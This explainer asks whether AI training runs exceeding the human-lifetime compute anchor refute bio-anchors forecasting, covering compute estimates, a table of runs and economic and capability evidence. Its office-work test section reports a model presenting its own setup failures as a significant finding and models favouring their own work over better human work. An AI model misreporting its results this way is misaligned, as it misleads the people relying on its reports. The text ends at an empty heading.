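# AI training runs that exceeded human lifetime compute without producing transformative AI

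## The lifetime figure and the argument from exceeding it

The lifetime figure is an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs from birth to about age 32, roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used it as one of several guides to how much computation it would take to train an AI system that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Scott Alexander called her draft the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. Developers have since trained models on more computation than the figure, in some cases hundreds of times more, and the world economy still grows at an ordinary pace. Whether this shows that the guide was wrong depends on what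 the figure was supposed to be a guide to, and people have meant at least three different things by it.

### Operations, rates and training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP is used for a total number of operations, and FLOP/s for the number performed per second. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At that peak speed, one chip would take more than 300 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would take just under four months. Each step in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 10^27 is a thousand times 10^24.

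Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, which start out more or less random. *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale, in which the network makes a guess about an example, receives the right answer, and changes its internal wiring to do better on similar cases, millions of times over. Every guess and change requires arithmetic. Training compute is the total arithmetic in the run that produces the model, excluding earlier experiments and later use of the model.

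Running a model once takes far less computation than training it, and older forecasts neglected the difference. In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the power of the brain, followed the falling price of computers, and expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a person can) about when a machine of that power cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra discussed these predictions in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021). Most of the predicted dates fell between 2010 and 2030, and she thought the forecasts left out the computation needed to find a program that would make such a machine behave like a brain. In her report, she tried to estimate that amount from six starting points taken from biology, which she called anchors. The smallest was the computation of a single human lifetime.

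### From the brain's rate to a lifetime's total

The rate comes from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He put the most trust in a method that counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

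Neurons may do complicated things internally. Cotra answered in the interview that synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so each neuron's internal computation would have to be more than a thousand times that of a synapse to make up most of the total. Some people find this far too simple for an organ that nobody understands well, and Carlsmith himself stressed how unsettled the science is.

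For the time, Cotra took a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as what an intelligent person needs to go from infancy to peak productivity. The rest is multiplication:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds

= 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith estimated a rate that would probably be enough, not the lowest rate that could work. He compared this to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not how few a cleverer design would need.

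The multiplication also treats growing up as a training run. This is partly fair, because Carlsmith's range was meant to cover the changes at synapses by which a brain learns. But the multiplication counts only computation after birth and omits what evolution had already put into the newborn. Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that humans are not blank slates, and that the structure of the brain already contains assumptions about what to look for and what to do with it. Cotra's separate anchor for evolution, the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, came to about 10^41 FLOP.

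### What counts as transformative

Cotra defined transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. She made this measurable by requiring economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold as growth in gross world product of about 20 to 30% a year.

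She told Filan that the definition was meant to avoid disputes over whether a machine has feelings, or whether one program or many would do the work. She conceded that it is not very concrete, so to estimate a cost she used the narrower idea of a "transformative model", meaning a single trained model that would bring about such growth if people ran many copies of it everywhere. She thought a virtual worker that could do any remote job as well and as cheaply as a person would be more than enough, and that something a little less capable might do.

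The test is economic, so a model could outdo specialists in many fields and still not meet the definition while the world economy grew by 3% a year. Karnofsky used the term more loosely, for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. By that definition, people could disagree for a long time about whether such AI had arrived.

### Three claims under one name

The strongest interpretation of the lifetime anchor, called the sufficiency claim here, is that about 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a transformative model with existing algorithms. Readers who see only the multiplication above will probably assume Cotra believed this, and some summaries encourage that assumption. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning, wrote in 2022 that under this anchor the compute needed is roughly what a child's brain performs while maturing.

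Cotra's own version, the lifetime hypothesis, starts at the lifetime figure and then moves well above it. It is a probability distribution with its middle about 1,000 times higher, near 10^27 FLOP, and she gave it a weight of only 5% in her overall forecast. She had several reasons for the shift:

- Models of the time already consumed far more experience than any person does. At human reading speed, the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, amounted to about 100 lifetimes, and GPT-3 was nowhere near transformative.
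- The things people build tend to cost far more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, by something like three to five orders of magnitude. Cotra thought of a lifetime's computation as similar to the cost of manufacturing an adult mind.
- Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. Researchers would have to build that in by trial and error, or pay for it in extra training.

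None of this yields a factor of exactly 1,000, and Cotra admitted that she chose it somewhat arbitrarily. She also estimated the compute requirement assuming the algorithms of 2020, or those that researchers could develop from them with a few years of work, and better algorithms would lower it.

The remaining claim is conditional on finding a good enough learning method. Cotra told Filan that if researchers could somehow "write down the baby's development algorithm", they would not have to write down everything an adult knows, because the machine could learn it quickly. Nobody has that algorithm, but if the estimate of the brain's computing rate is sound, the brain shows that some way of learning gets from infancy to adult competence on about 10^24 FLOP. On this reading, the figure is a floor in a loose sense. The requirement could fall to that level once someone found a good enough method,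 though a still better one might need less. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Steven Byrnes also treated the anchor conditionally, reasoning from assumptions about brain-inspired AI that he did not entirely hold.

### The argument

People were reasoning from the absence of transformative AI before any training run had passed the figure. Cotra did so in 2020. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. Many companies could have afforded that or far more, and she thought one of them would already have trained a transformative model if it cost so little. Two years later, Alexander argued more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten that if human-level AI were this easy, OpenAI should have built it by accident while working towards GPT-4.

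Now that runs have gone past the figure, the argument can take a stronger form:

1. The lifetime figure is roughly right: a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and adulthood.
2. Training runs have exceeded 10^24 FLOP.
3. Transformative AI has not followed.
4. If the lifetime anchor were right, transformative AI would have followed once training runs exceeded the figure.
5. Therefore the lifetime anchor is wrong.

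The form is valid, and premises 1 to 3 are matters of fact that evidence can settle, at least roughly. The difficulty is in premise 4, where "the lifetime anchor" has to mean the same thing as it does in the conclusion. Put each of the three claims in its place and there are three different premises:

- 4a. If 10^24 FLOP suffices with existing algorithms, transformative AI would have followed once training runs exceeded 10^24 FLOP.
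- 4b. If the requirement lies somewhere around 10^27 FLOP, transformative AI would have followed once training runs exceeded 10^24 FLOP.
- 4c. If 10^24 FLOP would suffice for some algorithm not yet known, transformative AI would have followed once training runs exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

The first of these, 4a, is close to true, but a project with enough compute may still lack other things it needs. Cotra warned that a lack of suitable data or training environments could hold a project back even when it could pay for the compute. A finished model also needs time to spread through an economy before it affects growth figures. A defender of the sufficiency claim could use these points to explain away one run, or the first year or two, but they become less convincing as rival companies, all of which would profit enormously from success, keep training larger models. So if premises 1 to 3 hold, the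 sufficiency claim is very probably false.

Premise 4b is false as stated. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the lifetime figure but is still 500 times smaller than the middle of Cotra's distribution. Her hypothesis can only lose credibility gradually, as training runs move up through the range her distribution covers and still don't produce transformative AI. Raw compute totals also understate how far into that range recent runs are, because those runs used better algorithms than those of 2020.

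The argument does not count against 4c at all. 4c is about an algorithm that nobody knows, and every run in the record used a known one. The failure of those runs to produce transformative AI is evidence about the algorithms they used. Even if premises 1, 2 and 3 were all true and runs exceeded the figure a thousandfold, it would be no less likely that a brain learns what it learns on 10^24 FLOP.

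The floor claim is safe from this argument because it predicts very little. It doesn't give a date or imply that anyone will ever find the algorithm. The search itself might also take a lot of compute. Cotra, for example, estimates that repeating evolution's search would take 10^41 FLOP. To get a year from the floor claim, a forecaster has to add an opinion about how soon researchers will discover something new, and the brain provides little evidence about that.

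Premise 1 is the only factual premise that all three claims share with the argument. An error in it would change the lifetime figure but not the logic. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range in Open Philanthropy's brain estimate, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP and the figure in each claim rises by a factor of 100. Premise 2 would then need to be checked again. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's count, which exceeds the central estimate of lifetime compute but is 40 times smaller than the high one.

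## Which training runs passed the figure, and under which brain estimates

Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, was the first training run that clearly used more than 10^24 FLOP. At least one run from late 2021 came so close that whether it passed depends on the counting method. By 2025 the largest known run had used about 500 times the lifetime figure. Few of these totals come from the developers. Researchers can work out the older ones from published details, but the leading companies mostly stopped publishing these around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. Since then outsiders have had to estimate the totals from chips, electricity, money or test scores.

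### How people estimate a run's compute

The most dependable method requires the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it trained on. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter causes for each token. To make its guess, the model multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Working out how the parameter should change takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

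6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a little under a third of the lifetime figure. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. The formula gives 8.6 × 10^23, just under the lifetime figure. A slightly more generous count, such as one that includes arithmetic the chips repeated to save memory, would put it above. For newer models that use only part of their network for any given token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

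When a developer doesn't give the size of a model, the hardware offers another way in:

training compute = chips × peak speed of a chip × seconds × utilisation

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them could perform at most 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and the share of peak speed they reach in practice is called utilisation. If utilisation was one third, the total was 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

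The utilisation is usually a guess. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for the main stage of training on a restricted version of Nvidia's H100 chip. Two careful compute estimates based on the same chips and dates can therefore still differ by a factor of two.

The number format can change the total by another factor of two. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The same chips running for the same three months will therefore perform twice as many FLOP if the developer chooses 8-bit numbers, though the model doesn't learn twice as much. Training runs have also become longer, which Epoch AI found accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

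Training compute can also be estimated from cost instead of the number of chips. Anthropic said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model (Willison, 2025). If training cost $30 million and each chip-hour cost $2, the run used 15 million chip-hours. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, that amounts to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used a similar statement to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

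For language models with no usable information about size, chips or cost, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it can calculate directly. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of models for which it was known and tried to recover it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which took almost exactly one lifetime's worth of compute.

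Inferring compute from scores is poorly suited to this argument because it assumes that a given amount of compute produces a given level of ability, and the argument is about whether that is true. The method overestimates the compute used by a developer with unusually good algorithms. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The estimates for the important runs above the figure don't depend on scores. PaLM's comes from the formula, and those for GPT-4 and Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, come from hardware and training time.

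### The record from 2019 to 2026

AlphaStar, at about 10^23 FLOP, was not the first run of its size. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs that played the board game Go, passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017. It counted no other model at that scale until 2020, so it must have put AlphaStar somewhat below 10^23.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. The actual intervals were uneven. GPT-4, the first known model above 10^25, came 11 months after PaLM, and Grok-3 came 23 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26.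 Rahman and colleagues had calculated a year earlier that fourfold annual growth would produce such a model in 2024, slightly earlier than it appeared.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Although newer, GPT-5, released that summer, used less compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and the publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend.

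OpenAI had practical reasons not to attempt that. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total and needed some of them to serve its users and test new ideas. Researchers had also found that extra training in reasoning, after pretraining, gave comparable gains for much less compute. Even if GPT-5 used only a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, it would still have used six times the lifetime figure.

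The totals for 2026 are less certain. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh also puts the total at fifty million times the 1.8 × 10^19 used for GPT-1, or about 9 × 10^26.

For Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, Vladimir Nesov inferred 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov is an outside commentator who works from public information about chips and data centres, and Anthropic has not confirmed the number. *My picture of the present in AI* contains the sum behind figures of this kind:

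1. A leading AI company had one to two gigawatts of computing power in late 2025, and might have given 300 megawatts of it to one run.
2. That much power supports about 200,000 H100s, which together perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in the 8-bit format.
3. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Every step is reasonable, but the result only estimates what a company of that size could have spent on a run, not whether Anthropic wanted to spend that much.

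In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less compute. He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute goes into Claude, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

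In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that took more compute, and assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Nesov also lowered an earlier forecast for Anthropic's next, larger run from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, partly because the company may have used the 16-bit format. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gave an outside estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, before any further training. Nesov now thinks that Opus 4.5 was probably below 10^26.

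| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | about 10^23 | 0.1 | Cotra's figure |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 0.3 | parameters and tokens |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.9 | parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | leaked hardware details |
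| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | hardware and training time |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less pretraining than GPT-4.5 | below 64, pretraining only | Epoch AI, as reported by Transformer |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10^26 | below 100 | Anthropic, as reported by IT之家 |
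| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 9 × 10^26 | 900 | newspaper figure, relayed by Parekh |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,300 | outsider's inference, made before Anthropic's statement |
| Fable 5.0 | 2026 | perhaps 3 × 10^26 | 300 | outsider's supposition, made after it |

Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok-3, it would have reached almost 10^28 FLOP by December 2026. No estimate in the table comes near that. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic's statement suggests that at least one leading developer has been improving its models without much larger runs.

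### Whether to count reinforcement learning and failed experiments

Training now has two main stages, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In the second stage, the model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well the attempts turn out. It learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things.

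A comparison with a human lifetime should include reinforcement learning, because the lifetime figure covers every second of a person's first 32 years, including time spent practising and being corrected. The published numbers don't consistently include it. Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 does, according to backslashN, but the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only pretraining. GPT-5's total may therefore be closer to GPT-4.5's than the table suggests, or even above it.

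The second stage used little compute in the early reasoning models. It has since grown a great deal, and the outside guess for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 is based on the assumption that it had come to use as much compute as pretraining. If so, counting it doubles the total. When compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling moves the date of crossing a threshold by about five months, which doesn't change whether runs have passed 10^24.

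Some models also learn from the output of larger ones. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5, and Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The smaller model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger one. The human figure also excludes the computation in parents' and teachers' brains, so the comparison is still fair in that respect. But a small total doesn't show that anyone could have produced the smaller model without the larger one.

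Experiments are a bigger item than either. Before a final run, developers test ideas at small scale, produce artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with all spending on computation for research and development:

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
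| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies are based on documents they published when they went public. OpenAI's is an outside estimate, and all three have wide margins of error. The figures are also in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, because failed jobs and waiting leave chips idle. If OpenAI's final runs accounted for a tenth of the spending, they used more than a tenth of the FLOP.

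Counting the compute used for experiments as well as final training runs would put the crossing earlier. The total compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-3 would have passed 10^24 FLOP in 2020 if the final run made up less than about a third of it. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, and the split between experiments and final runs in 2024 is a weak guide to 2020, when the field was much smaller.

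But experiments don't correspond well to anything in the lifetime figure. Developers use them to find a learning method, and the human counterpart of that search is evolution, which Cotra counted separately. A child doesn't have to repeat that search, and a developer who has found a good method can train the next model using only the compute for that run. A count that includes failed attempts by machines should also include failed attempts by people. For example, a world champion at Go is one of many thousands of people who trained seriously, most of whom never came close to that level.

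So the final run, including reinforcement learning, is the right total for testing whether a lifetime's worth of compute is enough. The full research budget measures how much it takes to develop a capable model the first time.

### How the date depends on the brain estimate

All the multiples so far assume that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so the date when a training run first exceeds that total depends on the brain estimate used.

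| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | First known run above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, if nothing earlier | 2017 at the latest |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2017 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | PaLM, with Megatron-Turing NLG borderline | April 2022 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Grok-3 | February 2025 |
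| 10^18 | 10^27 | none confirmed | perhaps 2027 |

The date for 10^22 is the latest possible one. Rahman and colleagues found that the two Go programs used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, but an earlier model could still have passed 10^22.

The date when training runs first passed human lifetime compute moves by about eight years between the bottom and top of Carlsmith's range of brain estimates. Errors in estimating the runs' compute matter much less. When Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, its average error is a factor of 2.2, equivalent to about six months of growth. Even if the estimate for GPT-4 were five times too high, GPT-4 would still have used four times the central lifetime figure. The length of a lifetime also matters little. Counting only the first 18 years lowers the central figure to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which Megatron-Turing NLG had already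 passed in 2021.

If the lowest brain estimate is right, AlphaGo Zero used more than ten human lifetimes of computation and could only play Go, and Grok 4 used about 50,000 lifetimes. Training runs would then have been contradicting the sufficiency claim for nine years, by a margin too large for differences in number formats to explain.

The lifetime figure is much easier to defend at the top of the range, where a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 used about a fifth of that, and most of the 2026 Claude models used less than one lifetime. The runs that passed the figure are recent and not far above it: Grok-3 used 4.6 lifetimes, Grok 4 about 5, and GPT-6 Astra about 9. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment fell short of expectations. Going by McCandlish's statement, Anthropic has trained few models above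 that threshold.

Someone who puts the brain at 10^17 FLOP/s could fairly object that the first runs past the figure didn't use the best methods available. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers told Transformer that xAI had neglected the algorithmic improvements its rivals were making. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". GPT-6 Astra weakens this objection, though it is one model and its compute total comes from a newspaper.

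Carlsmith did not rule out rates above 10^17 FLOP/s, which could be right if the internal workings of neurons matter much more than he assumed. At 10^18 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10^27 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra falls just short of that. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model on at least that much before June 2027. You expected no pretraining run of that size until 2027, and the run Nesov expects from Anthropic would be large enough.

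Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, a lifetime comes to 10^30 FLOP, about a thousand times the largest run in the record. Even if training compute grew fivefold every year, developers wouldn't reach that figure until about 2031. At that figure, premise 2 of the argument would be false, and the absence of transformative AI would not be evidence against the sufficiency claim.

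Raising the brain estimate weakens the evidence that past training runs provide against the sufficiency claim, but it also makes it harder to explain why the human total should set the scale for machines. Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP already write software and solve science problems. If a person needs 10^30 FLOP to grow up, these models acquired those abilities with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, and a human lifetime would be a poor guide to how much a machine needs.

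## Whether transformative AI has failed to arrive

By December 2026 no AI had met the economic definition of transformative AI. The world economy was still growing by about 3% a year, far below Cotra's threshold of 20 to 30%. But the lifetime anchor concerns the training of a capable model, and economic growth is a late and indirect sign of whether anyone has trained one. Model capabilities are more direct evidence, and that evidence is much more mixed.

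### Growth, productivity and work

World output is about $120 trillion a year. Annual growth of 3% adds $3.6 trillion, while 20% would add $24 trillion, roughly three quarters of the annual output of the United States.

The AI industry is still small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That is about ninety times what the company spent in 2023, but only one six-hundredth of $24 trillion.

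In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. This spending has been a leading driver of growth in private investment. But it is the cost of building AI, and GDP would include it even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

The effects of using AI should appear in other companies' accounts, and so far they mostly don't. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo of 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Their profit margins were flat, and so was their revenue per worker after inflation. The flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence against AI doing a large share of the work than the flat margins, which could result from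 competition passing all the gains on to customers.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. AI is therefore replacing people at some single tasks, whereas a virtual worker of the kind Cotra described would compete for whole jobs.

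Juniewicz and three co-authors at Epoch AI calculated that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Adding 2 points to ordinary growth would make it very good, but still far below 20%.

Falling prices also make AI revenue a poor measure of how much work AI does. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. A company that spends as much on AI as it did last year can therefore buy thirteen times as much work of last year's quality, while the seller's revenue stays the same. But if the extra work were valuable enough to transform the economy, the companies buying it would be producing much more, and the Apollo analysis gives no sign of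 that.

### What the models can do

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how often prime numbers occur that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Today's models are therefore capable of difficult reasoning, whatever else they lack.

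METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people METR tested.

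Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is closer to her first guess, but it had moved to harder tasks by then, so the comparison doesn't confirm either forecast.

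A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The gains of 2026 are all above 30 minutes, so they can't be dismissed as easy.

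A time horizon of 27 hours could matter even though most jobs last for years. Cotra argued in March that long projects mostly consist of shorter ones. Several people can share a month of software development, even though they couldn't usefully share an hour of debugging. She suggested that once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a project of any size by dividing it among the rest. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Her argument also depends on agents succeeding consistently, while a time horizon only requires success half the time.

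AI models do worst on work that calls for judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. No computer can check whether a new research direction was a good choice, and it may take years to find out.

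The same weakness may affect broader measures of progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

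### A test on ordinary office work

Epoch AI has tried to find out how much of its staff's work a model could take over. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six leading models 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

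Epoch AI scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, where 100% means it would be fine to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

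GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the output limit too low in a small experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher might make the first error but would be expected to notice it before writing up the result.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again reported results for six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. None met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their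 own work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check themselves.

The result "none on any task" is less bad than it sounds, because the test excludes a model's clearest success. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The best average was also 17 points higher in November than in October, which would be a remarkable gain in under a month if the two rounds were comparable.

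The sample is small, and a research organisation isn't typical of the economy. Still, the test has a big advantage over growth figures, because slow adoption can't explain the failures. Epoch AI was ready to hand over any task that a model could do properly.

### AI research and the current forecasts

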